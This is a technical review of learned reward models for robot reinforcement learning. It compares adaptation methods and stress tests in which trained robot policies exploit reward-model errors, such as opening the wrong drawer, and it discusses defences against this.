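The reward formula can change what a robot should do. Suppose a robot holds a plug just above a socket, where progress is 0.9. An attempt to insert it succeeds 80 percent of the time, raising progress to 1. Otherwise, the plug falls out of reach and progress drops to 0.3. If the only reward is the change in progress, an attempt earns 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04 on average and waiting earns 0, so the robot should wait forever. If success also earns a reward of 1 and the progress score is used only for potential-based shaping,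 the shaping terms cancel over the episode and an attempt is worth 0.8 on average. Tan and colleagues saw the waiting problem in their robots, which reached "good-enough" states and stayed there.

### A success signal from the same model

The theorem of Ng and colleagues protects the best policy for whatever reward the shaping accompanies. In Robo-Dopamine, that reward is not an independent measurement. To let the robot learn without a person watching, Tan and colleagues count the task as done when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95:

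$$r = \mathbf{1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) \ge 0.95\big] + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The theorem therefore guarantees that shaping does not change the best way to reach a state that the model scores at 0.95 or more. If a plug resting crookedly on the socket scores 0.96, leaving it there is an optimal policy, with or without shaping. The 85.0 and 63.2 percent in the table are rates of real success, so the adapted model's threshold was evidently good enough on those tasks, though the theorem does not guarantee that it would be.

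The adapted model guides the policy and decides when it has succeeded, so the ablation that removes adaptation worsens both guidance and success detection. A user with a reliable success sensor might therefore lose less than the ablation's 21.8 points by skipping the demonstration.

An optional check offers some protection by comparing the estimate from the starting picture with the estimate from the goal picture, on the assumption that they diverge in unfamiliar scenes. It gives the update a weight of $e^{-\alpha\Delta^2}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two estimates divided by their average. With α = 20, as in the simulated experiments, estimates of 0.58 and 0.62 give a weight of 0.91, while 0.4 and 0.8 give a weight of about 0.0001, so the progress score hardly moves. But the check misses any state where both estimates, which come from the same network, are wrong in the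 same way.

### Labels for stalls, drops and recoveries

Progress labels based on time have a further weakness when a policy is still learning, because they keep rising while the robot drops things, hesitates and tries again. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds labels for these events. The exact progress after a cup slips from the gripper is unknown, but it is clearly lower than just before the slip.

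Their annotators mark four kinds of event: a stall, a loss followed by a recovery, a loss that lasts until the end of the recording, and a point after which the robot gets no further. Each becomes a constraint on the model's scores. For a loss followed by a recovery, let $p_a$ be the score just before the loss, $p_r$ the score after the recovery and $p_t$ the score at a moment in between. The penalty is

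$$\max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\big)^2$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.1, or less when the scores are very low. If the cup scored 0.60 before the drop and 0.62 after the robot picked it up again, a score of 0.55 while it lay on the table incurs a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025, and any score up to 0.50 incurs none. Successful attempts without such events still get ordinary progress labels, which set the scale.

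The training has three stages. The first uses about 20,000 hours of successful robot demonstrations and human videos. The second adds around 67,000 recorded robot attempts, most of which contain marked events. The third adapts the model to the target tasks, using the same mixture of labels. For this last stage, a person needed only about a minute to mark the events in five flawed attempts at one task.

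### Four suites of simulated tasks

Nie and colleagues compared their model with adapted versions of Robo-Dopamine and Robometer on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated table-top tasks. They used four suites of ten tasks each, the last of which has longer tasks such as putting two pots on a stove. In each case, they trained a small network to correct the actions of a frozen general-purpose robot policy. They added each model's reward to the simulator's true success signal as potential-based shaping. The table shows success rates in percent, with the spread over five runs.

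| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 36.8 ± 6.8 | 47.4 ± 3.1 | 66.4 ± 3.4 | 26.8 ± 8.8 |
| Robo-Dopamine, adapted | 36.7 ± 4.8 | 57.6 ± 6.1 | 64.0 ± 3.9 | 31.7 ± 4.9 |
| Robometer, adapted | 34.0 ± 5.0 | 60.6 ± 6.5 | 56.4 ± 5.7 | 40.9 ± 19.0 |
| Event2Reward, adapted | 46.9 ± 6.9 | 72.2 ± 3.0 | 76.3 ± 3.6 | 54.6 ± 8.7 |

Event2Reward was about 10 to 14 points ahead of the next best method on every suite. The other two adapted models helped on the Object suite and, less clearly, on LIBERO-10. They did no better than the sparse reward on the Spatial suite, and both did worse than it on the Goal suite, Robometer by ten points. So a reward model pretrained on a huge collection of robot videos and then adapted to the target tasks can still give worse results than using no reward model.

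The success signal came from the simulator itself, so the shaping could not have changed which policy was best. It must have slowed learning instead, as Wiewiora's result predicts for a bad potential. Training was limited to 200,000 steps in the first three suites, and a policy that learns slowly looks bad under a fixed limit.

The comparison between the adapted models is uneven. Robo-Dopamine was adapted using its own recipe, with one successful demonstration per task. The other two were adapted on 200 recordings per suite, about 20 per task, and more than 40 percent of these were failures or clumsy successes. But Robo-Dopamine's pretraining data included LIBERO, while Nie and colleagues kept it out of theirs until the last stage.

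The table has no unadapted reward models, so we cannot use it to measure the effect of adaptation. The closest comparison is a separate experiment on four LIBERO-10 tasks, where Robometer without adaptation reached 49.6 percent and the sparse reward 27.1 percent, a gain of 22.5 points. Adapted Robometer gained 14 points over the sparse reward across all ten tasks. Because the task sets differ and the spread is around 20 points in both cases, these results don't establish whether adaptation helped or hurt.

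### Four trajectories or twenty

For the Object suite, Nie and colleagues repeated the adaptation with 40 recordings instead of 200, or about four per task. They also tried both amounts on a model that had skipped the second training stage, the one with 67,000 real and simulated attempts. These are success rates in percent after two lengths of policy training:

| Recordings per task | Second stage | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
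|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 67.0 | 83.9 |
| 20 | yes | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| 4 | no | 64.5 | 77.7 |
| 20 | no | 70.1 | 80.2 |

Cutting the recordings by four fifths lowered the full model's score by about 5 points at the shorter budget and by less than 1 at the longer one. Even the weakest combination scored 64.5 percent, well above the sparse reward's 47.4 percent. It also scored slightly higher than Robometer with 20 recordings per task, though the difference was within the spread. On this suite, the number of recordings mattered less than the model and the labels.

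The margins are wide, and each row is based on one adapted reward model and, for the smaller set, one choice of 40 recordings. Nie and colleagues warn that the result does not prove four recordings are as good as twenty. The small set was also well chosen for the method, with 15 clean successes spread over all ten tasks and 25 attempts with marked events. A figure for zero recordings is missing and would be the most useful one to add.

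### On real robots with ten recordings per task

The real-robot test used six tasks and ten recordings of each, five successful and five flawed. Each policy trained for 30 minutes, including resets, and a person judged success. The success rates, in percent, are averages over three tasks, with three training runs per task:

| Reward | Precise insertion | Moving objects and pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|
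| Sparse only | 23.3 | 66.7 |
| Robometer, adapted | 37.8 | 81.7 |
| Event2Reward, adapted | 60.0 | 90.0 |

Both models had the same ten recordings and both beat the sparse reward, so the poor results on the Spatial and Goal suites did not recur on these tasks. Robo-Dopamine, again with one demonstration, did worse on average than Robometer. In one extra run per method, the policy took 15 minutes to reach ten plug insertions in a row with Event2Reward and about 45 minutes with the sparse reward alone. Nie and colleagues did not run an unadapted reward model here either.

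### What failures contribute during adaptation

The four-task LIBERO-10 experiment is more informative about the kind of data than about the amount. Nie and colleagues trained a general vision-language model on 2,000 clean successes from LIBERO, then continued its training in several ways, some of which also used 2,559 failures and flawed successes. These datasets are far larger than a few-shot set, but every version started from the same model and had nearly the same training budget.

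| Reward | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Sparse only | 27.1 |
| Robometer, not adapted | 49.6 |
| Progress labels on successes | 46.1 |
| The same, plus comparisons of whole attempts | 46.9 |
| The same, plus event labels | 74.7 |
| Event labels only | 17.9 |

Training on thousands of local successes gave a reward no better than off-the-shelf Robometer. Adding local failures improved the reward, but only with labels marking when each failure happened. The version trained with comparisons had the same failures available and learned to pick the successful attempt from a pair about 95 percent of the time, yet its policies did not improve. A dense reward depends on the change in score from one step to the next, and knowing which of two whole attempts went better does not determine those changes. This qualifies Robometer's offline results, where comparisons doubled the model's ability to rank attempts.

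The last row shows the opposite problem. A model trained on event labels alone scored 59 percent of moments after a drop lower than the moment before it, more than any other version. But its scores varied by only 0.002 over a typical attempt, so the shaping reward was close to zero. The best version overall scored only 54 percent of such moments lower, against 42 percent with progress labels alone. The policies learn well even though this version fails to lower the score in nearly half of these cases.

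### One demonstration, with and without failures

*ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest results before and after adaptation with a single demonstration. The model has 2 billion parameters and was pretrained on 400,000 robot trajectories from 30 datasets. It lists the remaining steps before giving a progress score.

Its progress labels weight each sub-task by its length, but keep every weight between 0.75 and 1.25 times an equal share. If a task has two parts that take 80 and 20 percent of the video, the limits change their weights from 1.6 and 0.4 to 1.25 and 0.75, so the long part counts for 62.5 percent of the task. Within each part, progress follows the amount of visible change, so the labels in a training video barely rise while the robot stands still, but they do rise if it waves its arm about.

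Feng and colleagues ran their test on the real-robot part of RoboFAC, the collection of mostly failed attempts on which Liang and colleagues had tuned Robometer with thousands of examples. They adapted ProcVLM and Robometer with either one successful demonstration per task or that demonstration plus one example of each type of failure. They tested Robo-Dopamine only without adaptation. The table shows how well each model orders the frames of successful attempts (VOC), its error in locating where failed attempts went wrong (lower is better), and its Matthews correlation for detecting success, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

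| Model | Adaptation data per task | VOC | Error on failures | Detecting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcVLM | none | 0.49 | 0.200 | 0.67 |
| ProcVLM | 1 success | 0.91 | 0.124 | 0.79 |
| ProcVLM | 1 success and failures | 0.93 | 0.119 | 0.81 |
| Robometer | none | 0.41 | 0.122 | 0.45 |
| Robometer | 1 success | 0.41 | 0.122 | 0.44 |
| Robometer | 1 success and failures | 0.40 | 0.122 | 0.45 |
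| Robo-Dopamine | none | 0.91 | 0.227 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-VL (2B) | 1 success | 0.88 | 0.199 | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning on one successful demonstration improved ProcVLM on every measure, including the two that involve failures it had never seen. The tests also included camera angles absent from the demonstrations. The scores in the VOC column again make the results look better than they are, since Robo-Dopamine orders frames almost perfectly without adaptation but is much worse than ProcVLM at detecting success.

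Surprisingly, the last row shows that Qwen3-VL detects success about as well after one demonstration per task as ProcVLM does with none. Qwen3-VL is the general model from which ProcVLM was built, and it has had no robot reward training. On this measure, one local demonstration per task helped roughly as much as pretraining on 400,000 trajectories, and the two together did better than either alone.

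Failure examples added only 0.01 or 0.02 to each measure here, whereas event labels had a large effect on LIBERO. The two experiments differ in nearly everything, including the number of failures and whether anyone trained a policy. ProcVLM may already have learned in pretraining most of what one failure of each type could show.

Robometer's scores before and after adaptation agree to within 0.01 throughout. Feng and colleagues suspect that its training on comparisons suits few-shot adaptation badly. The training run could also have barely moved its weights, which would explain the nearly identical scores. Robometer did adapt well to thousands of examples for Liang and colleagues, but success with that much data does not imply that a model will adapt to a single demonstration.

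Feng and colleagues also trained policies on two simulated two-armed tasks, after adapting ProcVLM and Robo-Dopamine on two demonstrations of each task and Robometer on 45. On the easier task, placing a container on a plate, all three rewards led to similar success, with Robo-Dopamine slightly ahead at the end. On the harder task, moving a can next to a pot, ProcVLM did best and Robometer second. Policies trained with Robo-Dopamine hardly improved on this task, even though the model had been adapted to it and its pretraining data included videos from the same simulator.

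### Broad training without adaptation

If pretraining covers enough robots and scenes, the user may not need to collect any new data. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *Large Reward Models*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on videos from 24 sources and used it unchanged on new tasks. Separate versions estimate progress, detect completion and identify which of two frames is closer to the goal.

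They tested the rewards in ManiSkill3, a simulator outside the training data, by continuing to train a policy that already succeeded 55.6 percent of the time. All of the reward models below are unadapted:

| Reward | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6 |
| TOPReward | 51.1 |
| RoboReward | 53.4 |
| General model (Qwen3-VL), asked for progress | 54.4 |
| Robometer | 57.4 |
| Large Reward Model, progress | 58.9 |
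| Simulator's own reward | 60.7 |

The best of the five zero-shot rewards closed about two thirds of the 5-point gap between the starting policy and one trained on the simulator's own reward. Three of the five made the policy slightly worse. Because the gap is small and each figure comes from a single trained policy, the ranking could change with another run.

The progress model did this even though its estimate fell within 0.2 of the label only half of the time, compared with 42 percent for the general model before robot training. The robot training made almost no difference to judging completion (69.4 percent against 69.2).

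On real robots, a policy attempted each task 60 times, and Wu and colleagues used the scores to choose which of those attempts it should copy. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Before | Chosen by general model | Chosen by Large Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38.3 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| Can onto cube | 43.3 | 31.7 | 55.0 |
| Open drawer | 46.7 | 18.3 | 61.7 |
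| Tissue out of box | 8.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 |

Training on robot data made the reward model dependable. The specialised model helped on all four tasks, while the general model was slightly better on one but badly misled the policy on two others. This is good evidence that zero-shot use can now improve a real robot. However, training a policy to copy selected attempts does not push it to exploit errors in the reward. Wu and colleagues also did not test whether a few demonstrations would have improved the scores further.

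### Five demonstrations and a short program

Xu and colleagues argue that both approaches leave the reward tied to how a scene looks. Their own reward, the short motion-scoring program that beat a tuned LIV encoder on recorded attempts, should still work when the scene changes because of its design. Somebody marks the gripper, the object and the target once, in a reference image. A pretrained vision model finds the same regions in the first frame of each new attempt, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. The program receives only positions relative to the object, so the colour of the table cannot affect the score directly.

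The learning has two loops, one in which a language model generates the structure of the program, such as "first approach the handle, then pull", and one in which a numerical search fits the program's thresholds and weights to the demonstrations. The robot does not need to practise during this learning. On a real arm, the resulting rewards guided training for inserting a peg, opening a box and unscrewing a bulb, and they worked without retraining when the team changed the position, the camera angle or the object.

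Xu and colleagues also identify a drawback of ordinary potential-based shaping. Because the shaping terms cancel, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment earns nearly the same total reward as one that never touched it. They argue that this makes it hard for the learner to credit partial success, so they add milestones that preserve earlier progress after a late failure. Nie and colleagues instead train their model to lower its score after such a drop, which penalizes the action responsible. Both teams report faster learning than with a sparse reward, but neither has tried the other's method.

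The program generalizes more narrowly than a large reward model. A program for opening boxes can be used on another box, but not for tasks involving bulbs.

### What the adapted models lose on other tasks

None of these studies measured whether adaptation makes a general reward model worse at tasks outside the adaptation set. Tan and colleagues changed the objects, layout and background, and success fell by 8 to 19 percent in relative terms, but they were testing the finished policies, which no longer use the reward. Nie and colleagues adapted one model per LIBERO suite and used it only on that suite's ten tasks. They monitored how well the model retained its pretraining during the second stage, but not after the final adaptation. Feng and colleagues tested new camera angles and new types of failure, but only on tasks for which the model had seen a demonstration.

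Fine-tuning may reduce generalization, since it often made image classifiers worse on unfamiliar images and made LIV worse on new tasks for a real two-armed robot. It is unclear whether large models that train for only 500 steps, as in *Event2Reward*, change too little for this to matter.

A user can avoid the problem by keeping the original weights and making an adapted copy for each task, as Tan and colleagues do. Worse performance on other tasks then doesn't matter, but every new task needs its own demonstration, so the user can no longer just type a new instruction and start training. Sharing one adapted model across many tasks would keep that ability if the drop in performance is small. Anyone with the four adapted LIBERO models could measure the drop without a robot by scoring each suite's recordings with the models adapted to the other three suites, and with the unadapted model for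 comparison.

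## Stress tests: what policies do when they optimise the reward

Success rates alone can't show whether adaptation removes exploitable errors or adds new ones. After adaptation, a robot that used to miss every handle might open the right drawer slightly more often and the wrong drawer much more often. So researchers have to train policies on the reward and look at how they fail.

### Early success classifiers

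Before pretrained encoders became common, researchers trained small image classifiers from scratch to recognise a finished task, then rewarded the policy for a high predicted probability of success. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a simulated four-legged robot rewarded by a classifier had to crawl to a point 3 metres away, but after training it ended up 2.71 metres from the goal on average. The classifier had learned to separate 500 success states from states reached by random movement. The policy could reach states unlike either group, where the classifier's output was unreliable.

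Their remedy, VICE, treats every state the policy visits as a negative example and keeps retraining the classifier as the policy learns. If a useless state scores well, the policy visits it, which adds it to the negatives and lowers its score. With VICE, the robot ended 0.64 metres from the goal. But once the policy starts to succeed, real successes also enter the negative set, so the method needs many positive examples. The experiments used 500 to 10,000 success states per task.

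Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced that number by asking a person for labels during training. At fixed intervals, the person judges whether the highest-scoring state since the last question shows success. The questions target high-scoring states because only those can be false successes. On a real robot, each task started with 80 success images, and the person answered 25 to 75 questions. The table shows success rates in percent over 10 trials.

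| Task | Classifier trained once | Policy's states as negatives | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

The classifier trained only once failed on every task, although it had more success images than most few-shot studies use. Both remedies add examples from the policy's own behaviour, which nobody can record before the policy starts training. Since these classifiers had no pretraining, we can't tell from these results how much a pretrained encoder would have helped.

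### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* runs the same kind of test on two general reward models, Robometer and RoboReward, without adapting either. A simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator measures both outcomes, while the reward model receives only eight camera frames and the instruction.

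The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded 17.2 percent of the time, with wrong-object failures in another 14.1 percent of attempts. The team trained copies of it on 5,040 attempts each, using different rewards, and tested them from the same 512 starting conditions. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
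| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on Robometer improved the policy by the usual measure but also produced slightly more new wrong-drawer failures than new successes. The policy, task and training method were the same in every row, so the reward must have caused the difference. The team eventually trained eight policies with Robometer and eight with the completion signal. Every Robometer run increased wrong-object failures by more than any completion run did.

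The published recipe ends an attempt once Robometer's predicted probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the probability passed 0.6 in 89 percent of wrong-object failures and only 73 percent of successes. A stricter threshold can help with other errors. In *VLAW* (2026), a fine-tuned vision-language model gave too many false positives when it answered yes or no, and far fewer when "yes" required a probability above 0.8. But no threshold can separate two outcomes if the model scores the wrong one at least as highly. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, Robometer still accepted wrong-object failures more often than successes.

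The effect also appeared on a real robot. The team built a full-size copy of the drawer scene and ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, with 120 trials per row:

| Policy | Success (%) | Wrong-object failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The two trained groups differ by 2.5 points in success, well within the margin of error. Their wrong-object rates differ by 14.2 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25.

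### Why the reward model looked accurate

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of .850, which most users would accept. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was .539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUROC of .914:

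$$\frac{72}{424}\times .539 + \frac{352}{424}\times .914 = .850$$

Most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little, and they hid the difficult ones.

The team then rescored stored videos with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", every group scored below 0.02, so Robometer does use the text. When it was "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer apparently detects drawer opening but doesn't match the instruction to a particular drawer.

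### When a failure becomes more common

*CriticHack* explains the results with a rule: an outcome becomes more common when its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it competes with. The rule comes from a standard formula for training with a penalty on moving away from the starting policy. If the starting policy produces an attempt $\tau$ with probability $\pi_0(\tau)$, the best policy under the penalty produces it with probability

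$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Adding up the attempts with outcome $c$ gives that outcome's new share:

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

When β is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so an outcome's share grows if its mean reward is above the mean over all attempts and shrinks if it is below.

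We can work this through with the drawer policy's starting counts. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. As a simplification, suppose each attempt has exactly its group's mean score, and take β = 0.5. Each count is then multiplied by $e^{2r}$:

| Outcome | Starting count | Mean score | Reweighted count | Share before | Share after |
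|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 88 | 0.64 | 316 | 17.2% | 29.7% |
| Wrong object | 72 | 0.61 | 244 | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 352 | 0.18 | 505 | 68.8% | 47.4% |

Wrong-object failures become more common even though they score lower than successes, because both replace the low-scoring failures. If the starting policy had produced only the 88 successes and 72 wrong-object failures, the mean score would have been 0.63, above the score for wrong-object failures, and the same reward would have slowly reduced them. Whether a policy exploits a given error therefore depends on its other behaviour as well as on the reward.

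The team's own calculation uses the score of every attempt and sets β to match the increase in reward that training achieved. It predicts that success will rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the calculation gets the direction right but underestimates the rise in wrong-object failures. It can only account for changes in how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, while training can also create new ones.

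Under strong optimisation, the policy comes to produce mostly the kinds of attempts that score very highest. In a more restricted experiment, the team froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose which of 24 random inputs to give it. In two of these runs on the drawer task, successes fell from 22 to 8 out of 128 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. Someone tracking success would at least notice this kind of exploitation.

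Optimising the frozen LIV encoder's reward caused similar failures when a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block with a blue cube nearby. Over four runs, correct stacks fell from 81 to 16 out of 256 attempts and blue stacks rose from 72 to 177, although the average similarity score rose by less than 0.01. Selectors trained on the true outcome reached 226 correct stacks. LIV did not significantly increase wrong-object failures on the drawer task, or in stacking when the second cube was nearly red, so a frozen encoder's exploitable errors are hard to predict.

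### A prediction made before training

The rule requires only the starting policy's attempts, so the team could test its predictions before training. In the stacking task, the starting policy mostly chooses a cube by its position. If it stacks the wrong cube more often, it stacks the right one less often, so these two outcomes trade off against each other rather than against all failures.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions. When a nearly red cube was there and the target was in the first position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. The team predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in this arrangement but not in two others, one with the cubes swapped and one that mixed nearly red and blue decoys. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent with the nearly red cube in the second position. In the other two arrangements,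 they fell from 18 percent to zero, and success reached 88 and 84 percent.

The prediction was right in all nine studies that trained the full policy, and the team made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy. Someone has to label which attempts are wrong-object failures, but they can do this by watching the videos once.

### A small classifier trained on local labels

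The closest test of in-domain supervision in *CriticHack* uses a separate success classifier for each task. For the drawer, it is a linear head on frozen features from the policy's own cameras, which the team fitted to 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. Of these, 91 were successes. The team then trained policies from a second starting point, one that had already trained on learned rewards, using Robometer, the classifier, or the product of their scores. These are the changes in percentage points:

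| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Local classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × local classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

A small head trained on local labels did much better than a general reward model trained on a million trajectories, and combining the two added nothing. Similarly, in stacking, multiplying LIV's score by a local classifier raised correct stacks from 16 to 224 out of 256, but the classifier alone reached 225.

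These results show that local labels can remove an exploitable error, but not that a few demonstrations would. The drawer classifier needed 384 labels and the stacking one 2,536. Three quarters of the drawer attempts came from policies at various stages of earlier training, including some optimised against the learned reward, so the labels covered the kinds of failure that optimisation produces. The team also replaced or multiplied the reward model's score without changing its weights.

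*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a related result for image captions. It uses a linear head on frozen vision-language features to pick the best of several captions written by a model. Retraining the head on checked outputs from that model improved its choices but lowered its accuracy on standard benchmarks. A user who relied on benchmark accuracy could therefore reject retraining that improves caption selection.

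### Putting the other objects back

The team also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, the program restores the simulator's recorded states, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, that drawer now appears untouched, so the attempt looks as if it achieved nothing.

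On the starting policy's attempts, the repair lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by only 1.9 points, almost the same as training on the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that Robometer had handled worst, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and wrong stacks disappeared. On the real robot, policies trained on the repaired reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the Robometer policies.

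Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Training on a simpler rule, which gives no reward if any other object moves more than a millimetre, cut successes from 88 to 25. In 85 of the 88 original successes, the starting policy had nudged another drawer that far.

The repair requires a simulator, so it can't score attempts during practice on a real robot. It also doesn't correct errors about the named object. If Robometer overrates a plug resting crookedly on its socket, putting the other objects back won't correct the score.

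### What demonstrations leave out

Suppose someone adapts Robometer with ten demonstrations of opening the middle drawer. Every video ends with the middle drawer open and a progress label of 1. A model that responds to any drawer opening fits these labels as well as one that responds only to the middle drawer, so fitting them doesn't require the model to distinguish the drawers. Cutting the videos short or playing them backwards doesn't help, because they still show only the middle drawer moving.

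Adaptation could even make the problem worse while making the reward more accurate. In the worked example, if adaptation lowered the mean score of the other failures from 0.18 to 0.05 and left the rest unchanged, successes would stand out more clearly from most failures. With β still at 0.5, success after training would rise from 29.7 to 33.3 percent, but wrong-object failures would also rise, from 22.9 to 25.7 percent, because the other failures they replace would score lower.

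Pairing the demonstrations with a wrong instruction, such as "open the upper drawer", gives some negative examples. But if all the videos show the middle drawer, a model can fit the labels from the word "middle" alone. Adding one demonstration of opening the upper drawer would prevent this, because each video could then be paired with both instructions, and neither the text nor the video alone would predict the label. *CriticHack* recommends examples of this kind, with the same action on a different object, for training general reward models. Robometer and RoboReward were both trained on mismatched instructions and still made the error, so broad mismatches are evidently not enough. No one has tested whether one or two well-chosen local mismatches would be.

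Some direct evidence suggests that rewards tuned on successes still overrate failures. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, tuned VIP and LIV rewards on ten real-robot demonstrations per task, keeping the visual encoders frozen. Both rewards stayed high on recordings of failed attempts, including one in which the robot dropped the object. There were only a handful of these recordings, and nobody trained a policy on the tuned rewards.

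### Training on failures

The obvious response is to include failures in the adaptation data. *Adapt2Reward* (2024) adapts a video-language model using failed robot videos as well as videos of people. It learns "failure prompts", trainable inputs that represent typical patterns of failure, and the resulting reward generalises better to new environments and instructions in two simulators. Failure data can only help with failures that resemble the recorded ones. The event labels of Nie and colleagues have the same limit, because they mark stalls and drops, and a robot can open the wrong drawer without stalling or dropping anything.

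Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *SOLE-R1*, that including failures in the training data reduces exploitation. Their 8-billion-parameter model describes what has changed in a video before giving a progress score. They trained it on about 41,000 robot videos, many showing imperfect attempts. In simulation, they made these by inserting random actions into demonstrations, after which the robot either stopped or recovered. They computed the progress labels from the actual distances between gripper, object and goal, so progress fell when the robot strayed. For real videos, they could create imperfect attempts only by reversing parts of the recording.

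They then trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks, with SOLE-R1's score as the only reward and no local tuning. These policies reached at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for policies trained with GPT-5, the best of the other models. To detect exploitation, they compared each model's scores with the true progress. With GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer current, most failed policies earned high scores for tasks they had not done. Most failed policies trained with SOLE-R1 earned low scores, because the reward was too flat or noisy to learn from.

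When Schroeder and colleagues removed the random-action videos and trained the reward model on expert videos alone, policies exploited it substantially more, learning to hover near the object or hide the failure from the camera. The expert-only version still included reversed videos, which several few-shot methods also use as artificial failures. Reversal teaches a model that progress can go down, but it shows only states the expert passed through. This comparison used thousands of videos, far more than a few-shot set.

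### Refusing to score unfamiliar states

Another defence is to withhold reward when the scene doesn't look like the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues train a reward from scratch on top of a standard image network, using 30 demonstrations per task. A vision-language model first divides the demonstrations into stages, such as approaching, grasping and placing. During policy training, one network identifies the current stage and another estimates progress within it.

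Two detectors look for unfamiliar scenes. The first tries to reconstruct the recent frames and sends the stage back to the beginning if its error is too large. The second measures the distance $d$ between the current features and those of the demonstrations. It then mixes the network's progress estimate with the progress of the most similar demonstration frames:

$$p = g\,p_{\text{network}} + (1-g)\,p_{\text{nearest}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{\kappa d}}$$

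Here κ is a positive constant. Even at a distance of zero, $g$ is only 0.5, so the network's estimate never counts for more than half. Beyond a fixed distance, progress within the stage is set to zero.

A third check requires a stable grasp before the reward can move past the grasping stage. When Yang and colleagues removed it, the reward advanced too early, and robots carried an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way. With all the checks, the reward beat VIP and LIV on 14 simulated tasks. However, the policies also received a true success signal, and the ablations did not remove the two detectors, so it is unclear how much the detectors contributed.

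Detectors of this kind should flag strange states, such as a gripper covering the camera. They are less suited to the drawer problem, because opening the upper drawer looks much like opening the middle one. A threshold strict enough to reject the wrong drawer might also reject correct attempts that differ slightly from the demonstrations.

### The missing comparison

No study has yet optimised policies equally hard against frozen and few-shot-tuned versions of the same encoder and counted the exploitative failures. Tan and colleagues came close with their one-demonstration ablation, but they reported success rates, which can rise along with exploitation.

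Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, provide another near match. They trained policies on CLIP similarity alone, once with a fixed encoder and once while tuning the same encoder with LoRA during training. The tuning needs no success labels. It relies on facts about the task, for example that a mirror image of a cart balancing a pole should get the same score, while an upside-down image should get a different one. For such tasks, the loss is

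$$L = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{std}\big(r(o), r(o^+_1),\dots\big) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{std}\big(r(o), r(o^-_1),\dots\big)$$

where std is the standard deviation, the images $o^+$ should score the same as $o$, and the images $o^-$ should not. The second term pushes scores apart without specifying which should be higher. If the encoder already preferred the upside-down image, this term could strengthen the mistake.

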